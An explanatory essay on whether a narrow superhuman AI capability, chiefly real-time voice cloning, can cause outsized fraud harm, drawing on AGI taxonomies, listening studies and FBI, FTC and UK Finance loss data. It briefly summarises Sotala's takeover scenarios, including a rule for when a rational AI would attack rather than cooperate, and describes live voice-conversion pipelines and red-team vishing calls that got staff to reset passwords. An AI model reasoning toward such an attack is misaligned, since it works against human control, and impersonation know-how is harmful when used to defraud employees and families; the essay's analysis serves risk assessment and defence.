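# Can one narrow superhuman capability cause outsized harm without general intelligence?

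## What does the question mean, and what would settle it?

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that performs one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, and has little or no skill at anything else. Some narrow systems do their task better than any person. Most writing about severe harm from AI concerns systems with broad abilities and goals of their own. Whether a narrow system could cause large-scale harm without these is a separate and more immediate question.

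A voice-cloning program, for example, only uses a recording of someone speaking to produce new speech in the same voice. It cannot pick a victim, find out who in a company may make payments, invent a reason for an urgent transfer or get the money out of the country. A criminal does all of that and uses the program to call an employee in the voice of the employee's boss. If the criminal steals a very large sum and would have failed without the cloned voice, then a program with no general intelligence has made that theft possible.

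Fraud of this kind is older than the software, and several established terms describe it. In business email compromise (BEC), the offender uses a false or hijacked business identity to get an employee to send money. Despite the name, the contact may come by telephone or video. CEO fraud is BEC in which the offender poses as a senior executive. Vishing, or "voice phishing", is deception by voice call to obtain money, passwords or access. A cloned voice could be used in any of these. The most demanding use is real-time impersonation, which means imitating a specific person's voice or face in a live exchange, where the impostor has to answer the target's questions.

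### Skill, breadth and agency

Arguments about dangerous AI often conflate how well a system does a task, how many kinds of task it can do, and whether it pursues goals. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates these properties. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do.) The paper sorts systems into a table whose rows measure performance against adults who already have the relevant skill. "Emerging" is about the level of an unskilled person, the middle rows stand for the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. The columns distinguish narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical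 tasks and can learn new ones.

Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, as superhuman narrow AI, along with the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. Superhuman skill without breadth has therefore existed for years. The open question is whether it can cause outsized harm.

For impersonation, "superhuman" needs a stated measure. It could mean copying a voice more faithfully than the best impressionist can. But a program that only matched the impressionist's fidelity would also exceed human ability if it could copy any voice in seconds at almost no cost. The same program can therefore be superhuman in speed or cost but not in fidelity.

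Agency is the ability to plan and carry out many steps toward a goal without being directed at each one. Morris and colleagues put the related notion of autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. They argue that greater capability makes the higher levels possible but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. A voice cloner in a criminal's hands sits at the tool level, where a human fully controls the task. Their example risks for tools are mild, such as loss of skill through over-reliance, and misalignment appears only at the agent level. Those examples assume a fairly honest user. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the risks of every narrow category, and of the weaker general ones, probably stem more from human actions, including malicious misuse. That is close to the claim about the voice cloner, though they do not estimate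 how large such harm could be.

The two columns are a simplification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality into several levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues treated it as binary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) interprets the 2023 scheme less strictly, with intelligence as continuous and having many dimensions. In fraud, for example, a voice cloner joined to a language model that can hold a conversation is broader than the cloner alone, so harm that depends on the conversation is weaker evidence about narrow systems.

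A narrow AI can be part of a system that isn't narrow, if "system" includes the person using it. The criminal with the voice cloner supplies the general intelligence that the cloner lacks. The table by Morris and colleagues has a cell for generality that people supply. Its example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that gives small jobs to human workers.

Answering the question requires estimating how much of the harm the single capability explains and how much the criminal would have caused anyway. Without this quantitative part, the claim could be dismissed as trivial, since a crowbar also helps burglars without having general intelligence. The answer also bears on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards for a model.

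### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, and a voice cloner falls far short of that. His points that AI systems may have very uneven skills, and that one strong skill may help a system gain others, also apply to lesser capabilities. The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis was writing about intelligence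 as a whole, but his objection applies at least as strongly to a single skill.

In the post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) considered an AI with only the abilities needed to take over the world. Such an AI would be a grave danger without being superintelligent, which means superhuman in every domain. Sotala called these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In this account, how good an AI must be at one of them to be dangerous depends on the defences it meets. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter behind the post, Sotala held that crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence.

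The chapter is nonetheless mainly about AGI. Its full text, which a Polish magazine ran in translation as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), leaves most risks of narrow AI aside, and the AI in it usually makes its own decisions. Sotala uses a simple rule from earlier work by Shulman. A rational AI attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation),

where P is the chance that the attack succeeds and EU is the expected utility, or value to the AI, of each outcome. A voice cloner makes no such calculation. The criminal makes one much like it, and the program matters only so far as it raises P or makes an attempt cheaper. Sotala also observes that catastrophic damage probably needs no superhuman ability at all, since the people who control nuclear arsenals could do it today. On that view a superhuman skill is one route to great harm among several, and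 its presence at the scene proves little about the cause.

In a social media post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". Lee's (2023) Fox News article, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the post as a warning, but it is a forecast about the order in which two abilities arrive. Altman specified no particular harm and no measure of persuasion. His forecast also doesn't require a narrow system, because a model could be a superhuman persuader and broadly competent without having superhuman general intelligence.

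Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman's worry had shifted to models that subtly convince people of something by accident, because so much of the world talks to the same one. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. That reply has less force against impersonation. An impostor can exploit an employee's habit of doing what the boss asks without changing the employee's opinions, as long as the employee believes the boss is calling.

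### What counts as outsized

"Outsized" harm can mean a single very large loss, such as one transfer that empties a company's account. It can also mean a very large yearly total made up of small losses, such as $300 million lost by a million households at $300 each. Or it can mean a loss that is large relative to what the offender spent, as when $10 of computing time brings in $10,000. A capability may cause outsized harm in one of these senses but not the others. For example, cheap automated calls could raise the yearly total without ever producing a record theft. The first two senses overlap when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large cases make up much of the total.

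In each sense, harm is outsized in the way that matters for AI if it is far larger than the same offenders could have caused without the capability. The yearly totals from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), for example, don't measure that difference. They cover reported losses to online crime of all kinds, so they could be large even if AI contributed little.

Voice-cloning fraud is also far smaller in scale than the harms Bostrom and Sotala considered. Sotala uses "catastrophic" only for events that might kill ten million people or more. Fraud can ruin families and bankrupt firms, but evidence that a cloned voice enables large thefts would not show that some other narrow system could cause a catastrophe of that size.

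### Four tests

Whether one narrow capability explains a large harm is a question about causes, and four narrower questions make it answerable.

1. Is the capability better than the best human impostor? The comparison has to be a realistic one. Morris and colleagues point out that a fair safety benchmark for a self-driving car may be a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is what the car would replace. A human impostor likewise has aids: a poor telephone line, a false caller ID, a hijacked email account. Performance in a laboratory may also overstate performance in use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "expert" for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only "competent" in practice, because most users found it hard to write good prompts.

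2. Would the loss have happened without it? The difference between what an offender achieves with an AI system and what the same offender would achieve without it is the system's uplift. A cloned voice on the line during a theft does not establish uplift, since the employee might have paid on the strength of an email. Equally large thefts by impostors who used no AI would count against it. Experiments that give some targets the cloned voice and others a plain one would be more direct evidence.

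3. Are the other steps of the crime already available? The offender has to choose a target, learn how the firm approves payments, find accounts to receive the money and manage the cash-out, which means moving stolen funds beyond the reach of banks and police and making them spendable. If any of these is scarce, a better voice will run into that limit. If all of them are easy to buy, a convincing voice might be the one missing part. Easy availability cuts both ways, however, because criminals who can buy everything else may already be stealing large sums without the voice.

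4. Does the harm grow when the capability improves? If imitation is what holds thieves back, better or cheaper imitation should bring larger or more frequent losses, at least until defences catch up. Once listeners can no longer tell the copy from the original, further gains in fidelity should add little, though a fall in cost could still multiply the number of attempts. A rise in total fraud over the same years is poor evidence by itself, since fraud can grow for many other reasons.

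The claim holds in full only if the loss would not have happened without the capability and the answers to the other three questions are all yes. A program could imitate voices better than any human impressionist without increasing losses, if employees were already paying impostors who sounded nothing like the boss. A mediocre mimic that costs almost nothing could also do a great deal of damage by being used many times, but that harm would be due more to its low price than to any superhuman ability.

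## How does real-time impersonation work, and is it better than a human impostor?

Text-to-speech software takes a written sentence and a sample of the target's voice, and generates audio of the sentence in that voice. Voice conversion takes an impostor's live speech and outputs the same words, with the same timing, in the target's voice. Most experiments on whether people can recognise cloned voices have used text-to-speech, but voice conversion is much easier to use on a live call. The evidence on deception is therefore partly about a different technique from the one a caller would use.

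### Separating the words from the voice

Both methods usually rely on a compact description of how the target sounds. A neural network called a speaker encoder turns a recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice and not the words. The network learns from many labelled recordings, until clips of one person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. Researchers compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

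c = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the voices become less alike.

Voice conversion keeps the impostor's words but uses an embedding of the target's voice to make them sound like the target. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system. Before the conversation starts, the system computes a 192-number embedding from a recording of the target, along with a more detailed record of which frequencies are strong at each moment in the recording. As the impostor talks, an encoder compresses each short stretch of speech into a set of numbers, another network shifts those numbers towards the target's voice, and a decoder turns the result back into sound.

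The separation is imperfect. Zheng and colleagues point out that the embedding, the numbers representing how a speaker sounds, may also carry traces of the words. The embedding also doesn't hold everything that makes a voice recognisable. When they removed it, similarity to the target in a Chinese test fell only from 0.72 to 0.61, so much of the likeness came from the frequency record.

The ideal training data for such a system is pairs of recordings in which two people say the same sentence with the same timing, but these are rare. Zheng and colleagues used an older voice converter to generate them, producing about 20,000 hours of artificial speech from 10,000 hours of real English and Chinese speech. The finished system needs only a recording of a person to imitate them, even if that person is not in its training data.

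Voice conversion keeps the impostor's timing and choice of words. It can give a caller the finance director's voice, but not the director's turns of phrase or knowledge of last week's meeting.

Live face replacement divides a picture in much the same way. Recent video models separate a person's identity from their motion, so one set of movements can drive different faces (Fortune, 2025). In a video call, the software finds the impostor's face in each camera frame, extracts the expression and head angle, and draws the target's face with both. At 25 frames a second, it has 40 milliseconds (ms) for each frame.

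This time limit lowers quality. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that live replacements still look worse than fakes processed afterwards. Training a custom model for one of its live methods took at least 5,000 images of the target. But in NYU's *Real-time video Deepfake scams are here. This tool attempts to zap them*, researcher Govind Mittal puts the requirement at about ten photographs.

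### Why delay matters

In a live exchange, the impostor has to answer before the silence becomes suspicious. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) assembled artificial dialogues meant to sound human and left 180 to 230 ms between turns, a rough guide to the normal gap.

Typed text-to-speech is much slower than this, because a ten-word answer takes ten seconds to type at 60 words a minute. Prerecorded sentences are quick, but they fail when the target asks something unexpected.

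Voice conversion is faster because it starts while the impostor is still talking. Zheng and colleagues divide its delay into two parts:

T(latency) = T(model) + T(compute)

T(model) is the amount of speech the system must take in before it can output anything, and T(compute) is the processing time. T(model) is 240 ms, made up of the 120 ms being converted, a 20 ms overlap that smooths the joins, and 100 ms of later speech that helps the system render the current sounds. T(compute) is 58 ms, which brings the total delay to about 298 ms. The delay does not build up over a long sentence, because the system processes each 120 ms of speech in only 58 ms.

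Other systems are faster or need less computing power. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a total delay of 77 ms. *MeanVC* (2025) reports about 212 ms on a single core of an ordinary processor. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that doesn't wait for later speech. Its delay is well below the 40 to 60 ms typical of comparable designs, although that figure leaves out processing time.

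A simple estimate of the delay in one turn assumes that the impostor either starts to answer after 200 ms or has to type ten words. The connection adds some delay in every case.

| How the impostor answers | Before the answer starts | Added by the software | Silence the target hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own voice | 200 ms | none | 200 ms |
| Voice conversion, fast system | 200 ms | 77 ms | about 280 ms |
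| Voice conversion, slower system | 200 ms | 298 ms | about 500 ms |
| Typed text-to-speech | 10,000 ms | time to generate speech | more than 10 seconds |

A target could attribute a half-second pause to a bad connection or a moment's thought, but ten seconds of silence before every answer would be much harder to explain.

### What live demonstrations have achieved

Live impersonation of face and voice together dates back to at least 2023. IT Brew's *At DEF CON 31, deepfakes go real time* (2023) describes a hacking conference talk in which security researcher Gal Zror impersonated his company's chairman and then the conference's founder. The demonstration showed that the technique could run live, but it did not test whether anyone would be fooled, because the talk was about the technique itself.

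*Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* (Alobera, López and Lasa, September 2025) describes a live voice converter built by NCC Group, a security company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. The company trained the converter for a few hours on modest hardware, using a few minutes of public recordings of each person it impersonated. It then used the converter with a false caller ID to call real organisations that had commissioned the tests. The callers obtained confidential information and got staff to change email addresses and reset passwords.

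These are the strongest demonstrations of the technique in use, but they don't show how much the voice contributed. Alobera and colleagues don't report a success rate, the delay, or a comparison with the same calls in an undisguised voice. A specialist in telephone deception studied the target's speech rhythms and the client's internal procedures, prepared scripts and pretexts, and then ran the conversations. Live video was less advanced. The company had trouble synchronising the altered video and audio, and it found no system for both that matched its voice-only results.

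### Can people tell?

In listening studies, participants judge either whether two clips come from the same person or whether a single clip is human. The first judgment matters more for impersonation, because a voice can sound human without sounding like the person being impersonated.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked both questions. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the speaker was the same. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs from one real person, 83% of pairs of a real person and their clone, and 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices. The paper summarises the clone result as about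 80%.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a lower figure from a larger test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses. But they did so in only 69% of responses when both recordings were real and came from the same speaker on different occasions, and in 26% when the speakers were different people of the same gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

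The two results are closer than they look. In the test by Barrington and colleagues, the clone's score lies (83 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 81%, of the way from a different speaker's score to the genuine speaker's. For Tang and Groh, the same calculation gives (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), or 77%. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians and averages, but it suggests that Tang and Groh's lower figure reflects a harder listening task more than worse clones. They also found that when cloned speech had a high cosine similarity to the real voice, listeners answered "same" less often than the pattern for real recordings predicted. Similarity scores like those Zheng and colleagues report may therefore overstate how convincing the clones are to listeners.

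Listeners do worse when they have to say whether a voice is human. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, another 300 people heard one clip at a time. They identified 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real clips as human, where guessing would give 50%.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 50 listeners each, two of which included clones. Listeners called clones human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time in one experiment, and 70% and 72% in the other. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart, was 0.10 and 0.13. The researchers looked for "hyperrealism", in which artificial voices seem more human than real ones, and found none overall. Artificial voices that did not copy a real person were much easier to spot, and listeners called only about 40%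 of them human. The researchers did not test whether a clone sounded like its owner. They used single sentences read aloud, with breaths and background noise removed, so listeners had few of the cues that a conversation provides.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 participants heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half of them AI-generated, and classified 37.5% correctly. Participants could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so someone choosing at random among the three answers would score about 33%, not 50%. The result suggests that participants could not tell the difference, which agrees with the near-zero sensitivity reported in the paper. The sample was very small, with only two artificial and two human speakers, and the artificial voices were stock voices that did not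 imitate anyone.

Lavan and colleagues' listeners recognised stock voices fairly well, but Bhatti and colleagues' participants did not. Hesitations may explain part of the gap, because Bhatti and colleagues wrote "um" and "uh" into every script, and participants took these as signs of a human speaker. Brief practice may not help listeners much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that it changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech without improving their ability to pick it out.

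All of these studies played short recordings, so it is hard to say whether fake voices would be easier or harder to detect on live calls. Barrington and colleagues argue that real targets may be more easily fooled because they are not concentrating on the voice. But a person on a live call can ask questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy at telling real from artificial speech was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest using open-ended questions to draw a suspicious caller into a longer conversation. That advice is based on tests of text-to-speech clips and may work less well against voice conversion, where a real person supplies the hesitations and phrasing.

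A more important limit for CEO fraud is that most listeners in these experiments did not know the voices, while an employee may have spoken to the boss hundreds of times. Even with public figures, Tang and Groh's listeners correctly named the first speaker in only about a fifth of trials. There is little evidence on familiar voices. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of an animated character with a cloned voice, people who knew the original voice often noticed the likeness but also commented on its flaws. The published rates may therefore overstate how well a clone would fool a close colleague.

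Results for video are less consistent. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) judged 76% of clips correctly overall and 72% of the fakes, and they were as confident about fakes as about real clips. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) could not reliably tell real videos from face swaps. Their accuracy was only 23% on the better fakes of people they knew, so familiarity may not protect viewers. Both studies used recorded video. Live fakes look worse, so an impostor on a call may be less convincing than these results suggest.

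### The conversation is a separate skill

Even with voice conversion, someone still has to decide what to say. Li and colleagues tested whether AI systems that listen and reply in speech could do this convincingly. They recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between volunteers and nine such systems. Then 397 people listened to these and other recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was human. Judges accepted real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. For the AI systems, the rate ranged from 7% to 31%.

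Raters scored the systems close to people for logic and for remembering what had been said, but marked them down for flat or misplaced intonation, a lack of natural hesitation, and limited emotion and personality. Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech programs read out dialogue scripts. These recordings passed as human more often than most of the interactive systems did, but less often than real people, so good sound alone was not enough to make a system a convincing speaker. The judgments ended in September 2025, and newer models may do better.

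Voice conversion with a human caller is the clearest case for the claim that a narrow capability can cause outsized harm without general intelligence, because the software changes only the sound of the voice and the caller handles questions, interruptions and doubts.

### Is it better than a skilled mimic?

The software is superhuman in the range of people it can imitate, how quickly it can prepare a new voice, and how little it costs. The evidence does not show that it imitates people more accurately than the best human impostors can, and it has only a partial advantage in languages.

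None of the listening studies included a professional impressionist, so they did not directly test whether voice clones are more convincing than a skilled human mimic. The nearest comparison is with similar-sounding strangers, whom listeners mistook for the target in 11% or 26% of cases, depending on the study. Clones did far better, but the strangers were not trying to imitate anyone. A good impressionist would presumably do better than the strangers, but we don't know by how much. There is even less evidence on live voice conversion. Fifteen listeners rated the English output of Zheng and colleagues' system 3.98 out of 5 for likeness, where 5 meant an identical speaker, but no human mimic took the same test. The software probably imitates voices better than an ordinary impostor, but to be superhuman it would also have to beat the best mimics.

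The software's advantage over a human impostor is much clearer in the range of people it can imitate. Barrington and colleagues used one program to clone the voices of men and women aged 18 to 75. An impressionist has a limited repertoire and a single set of vocal cords, and may be unable to pass as a particular person of another age or sex, however long they practice.

Zheng and colleagues' converter also works across languages, giving an English speaker the voice of a Chinese target or the reverse, but the match is weaker. Similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.49 for English-speaking targets and from 0.73 to 0.52 for Chinese-speaking ones. The converter does not translate, so an impostor who speaks no Chinese still cannot hold a conversation with a Chinese-speaking employee. Text-to-speech can speak a language the impostor does not know, but someone or something has to write each reply in time.

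Software can prepare a new voice faster than a human impressionist, but it adds a delay to replies during the call. NCC Group needed a few hours to prepare each voice. Newer converters skip that step, and according to the Fortune article, a convincing clone needs a few seconds of audio. An impressionist has to study and rehearse each new voice, but can then reply without the added delay.

Voice cloning greatly reduces the cost of recorded messages. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the audio received $150 for it and used a service that offers cloning from $5 a month. Voice conversion saves much less on live calls, because a person still has to speak for the whole conversation. To make thousands of live calls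 cheaply, an offender would also need a language model to replace the human caller.

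## How much money does online deception take, and how much of it is traced to AI?

People reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026. The total comes from 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). People mentioned AI in 22,364 of these complaints (2%) and reported losing about $893 million in them (4% of all losses). Only a small part of the $893 million involves the capability at issue here, the live imitation of a particular person.

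### Where the AI losses fall

The FBI sorts complaints by type of crime and also labels those that mention AI, so readers can calculate what share of each type mentions AI.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (BEC) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
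| Tech and customer support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All types, including those not listed | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. About 83% of AI-related losses also involve cryptocurrency, compared with 54% of all losses. The FBI describes offenders who use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, and investment clubs that advertise with artificial videos of celebrities and chief executives. In a typical cryptocurrency scheme, a stranger slowly befriends the victim and then steers them to a fake trading platform, which doesn't require imitating anyone's voice.

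Two parts of the AI figure, $30 million in BEC and a little over $5 million in "distress" scams, are closer to real-time impersonation. In distress scams, which the FBI counts under confidence and romance fraud, the caller imitates a relative in trouble. Together the two parts come to about $35 million, or 4% of the AI losses and less than 0.2% of all reported losses. That total is still too broad, because the BEC figure includes emails that offenders wrote with a chatbot. Some AI-related government impersonation may also have involved imitations of real officials, and adding all $7 million of it raises the total to $42 million.

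The AI complaints that the FBI lists by type add up to only 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. The bureau doesn't explain where the other 8,868 complaints and $95 million belong. If all $95 million had gone to live impersonators, losses to live impersonation would still be about $137 million, or 0.7% of all reported losses. Some investment victims may also have met a fake celebrity on a live video call, but the FBI gives no separate figure for them.

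### Do frauds that involve AI take more from each victim?

The mean loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, against $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what an offender can take. Investment fraud, with a mean loss of $118,500, is far more common among the AI complaints, while phishing, which usually brings in much less, is rarer.

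If each of the 13,496 AI complaints that the FBI lists by type had involved the mean loss for its type, the losses would have totaled about $667 million, or $49,000 per complaint. They actually totaled $799 million, or $59,000 per complaint. By this estimate, the mix of crimes explains about three-quarters of the gap between the mean loss for these complaints and the overall mean. Losses in the AI complaints were still about 20% higher than in others of the same type.

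That 20% might be a real effect of AI, or it might arise because people who lose a great deal write longer, more careful complaints and so are more likely to mention AI. A few very large cases could also produce it. In BEC, the mean loss was $224,000 for complaints that mention AI and $123,000 overall, but the first figure is based on only 135 complaints.

### What a mention of AI measures

IC3 labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. The label is for tracking and depends largely on what victims know and choose to write.

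The label misses cases in which the victim did not notice the AI. In listening tests by Barrington and colleagues, even people asked to judge whether a voice was real or artificial mistook 39% of the voice clones for human. AI-written text is harder still to recognise, since a chatbot can write an email as fluent as a person's. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, and cites as evidence that AI-related investment losses were $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. But the same gap would appear if most of those offenders had used no AI.

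The label also includes cases in which the offender used no AI. The same listeners mistook about a third of the real voices for AI, so a victim who blames a voice clone may have spoken to an ordinary impostor. The label's wording could also let in a complaint that mentions AI only because the victim put money into a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading bot", even if the offender never used any AI.

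SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor only if AI had really played a part in all of those losses. The two kinds of error can be put in a simple formula:

A = T × v / u

Here T is the money lost in complaints that mention AI, v is the share of that money for which the mention is correct, and u is the share of all losses involving AI that victims label as such. A is then the total reported loss in which AI played some part.

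For BEC, T is $30 million. If every mention of AI is correct and victims notice AI in a tenth of the losses where it was present, A is about $300 million, or 10% of reported BEC losses. If AI was present in half of BEC losses, victims must have missed it or left it out of their reports in about 98% of those losses. That is quite possible for chatbot-written emails, which leave no trace, but harder to believe for cloned voices. An employee who paid because the boss phoned will soon learn that the boss never called, and a clone is then an obvious explanation for the familiar voice. The undercount is therefore probably smaller for live impersonation than for AI text, although no official figures separate the two.

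Even a correct mention of AI doesn't show that the fraud depended on it, since an employee who heard the finance director's cloned voice might have paid anyway. The formula therefore needs another factor, c, the share of the money that offenders could not have taken without AI. The harm due to AI is A × c, and the FBI's data contain no information about c.

### Lower and upper bounds

The FBI's totals don't establish that live impersonation caused any of the losses reported in 2025, because every offender who used a cloned voice could have succeeded without it. That is very unlikely, but evidence against it has to come from individual cases and experiments.

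Reported losses from crimes in which offenders pose as a particular boss, relative or official give an upper bound on losses from voice and face cloning. Business email compromise, confidence and romance fraud, and government impersonation come to about $4.8 billion, or 23% of all reported losses. The true figure must be far lower, because this bound assumes a cloned voice or face was decisive in every case, including romances with invented people and invoices with altered account numbers.

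If the AI label is accurate, the range is narrower, and live impersonation caused between $0 and $42 million of the losses that the FBI sorts by type, excluding any celebrity video calls in the investment cases. If victims recognised only a tenth of such losses, the top of the range would be about $420 million, or 2% of all losses reported to IC3. On any of these figures except the $4.8 billion, the voice cloner accounts for a very small part of online crime. But $42 million a year could still be outsized relative to the price of a $5 subscription, if the thefts would not have been possible without the clones.

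### Did losses speed up when voice cloning became cheap?

Reported losses grew from about $1 billion in 2015 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Voice cloning was cheap by January 2024, when someone used a service with plans starting at $5 a month to fake a call from Biden to New Hampshire voters. If cheap cloning had driven the growth, losses should have risen faster from about then.

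| Year | Losses reported to IC3 | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | about a third a year on average since 2015 |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew fastest, in percentage terms, in 2021 and 2022. Growth in 2024 and 2025 was close to the average for 2015 to 2020, when few criminals could have had a usable voice cloner. Dating cheap voice cloning to 2023 instead doesn't link it to faster growth, since growth that year was the slowest in the table. The dollar increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest, at more than $4 billion each, but a total that grows at a constant percentage rate rises by more dollars each year.

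Total reported losses are a poor measure of how much criminals gain by using AI to imitate a boss, because investment fraud alone accounts for about half of the increase since 2023. Losses from business email compromise (BEC) are a better measure. Reported BEC losses were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. They rose by 3% over two years, while total losses rose by two-thirds. The mean loss per BEC complaint fell from $137,000 to $123,000, so there is no sign that the typical theft grew.

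Losses to government impersonation barely changed in 2024 and then almost doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million. Only $7 million of the 2025 losses came from complaints that mention AI, though, and someone posing as an official does not usually need to imitate a particular person's voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also received 40% more reports of government impostors, a rise it attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls (FTC, 2026).

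BEC losses can rise or fall by $200 million or $300 million from one year to the next for no known reason, which could hide an AI contribution of that size. A larger contribution could also be hidden if better defences were reducing other BEC losses at the same time. But the trend makes it unlikely that cloned voices added billions of dollars to BEC losses within two years.

### Other official figures

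Consumers reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, up about 25%, according to the FTC's announcement of its impostor-scam data (2026). Impostor scams accounted for $3.5 billion of this, up nearly 20%. The FTC collects fraud reports from consumers and nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies and companies. Adding its totals to the FBI's could count some losses twice, because the same person can report to both.

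Of the $3.5 billion, nearly $1 billion went to people posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies. A customer doesn't know what an employee of the bank's fraud department sounds like, so any confident voice will do. Cloning a particular person's voice would add little to such a call, although AI could make the calls cheaper or remove a foreign accent. Contact through social media led to larger total losses than telephone calls or any other contact method, and about half of all losses came from investment scams, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

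According to the FTC, the number of fraud reports was stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More persuasive scams could explain the rise, but so could a change in who reports, if people who had merely received a suspicious message stopped reporting it. The statistic covers every kind of fraud and doesn't separate AI from other causes.

Britain has the most useful data for this question because its banks count CEO fraud separately. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banking trade body UK Finance, covers "authorised push payment" fraud, in which the offender tricks the account holder into sending the money. The figures come from member banks and include only successful frauds.

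| Type of fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO fraud | £4.8m | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £90.9m | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| False invoices and changed payment details | £68.8m | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| Investment scams | £109.4m | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| All authorised push payment fraud | £420.7m | £583.2m | £484.0m | £576.4m |

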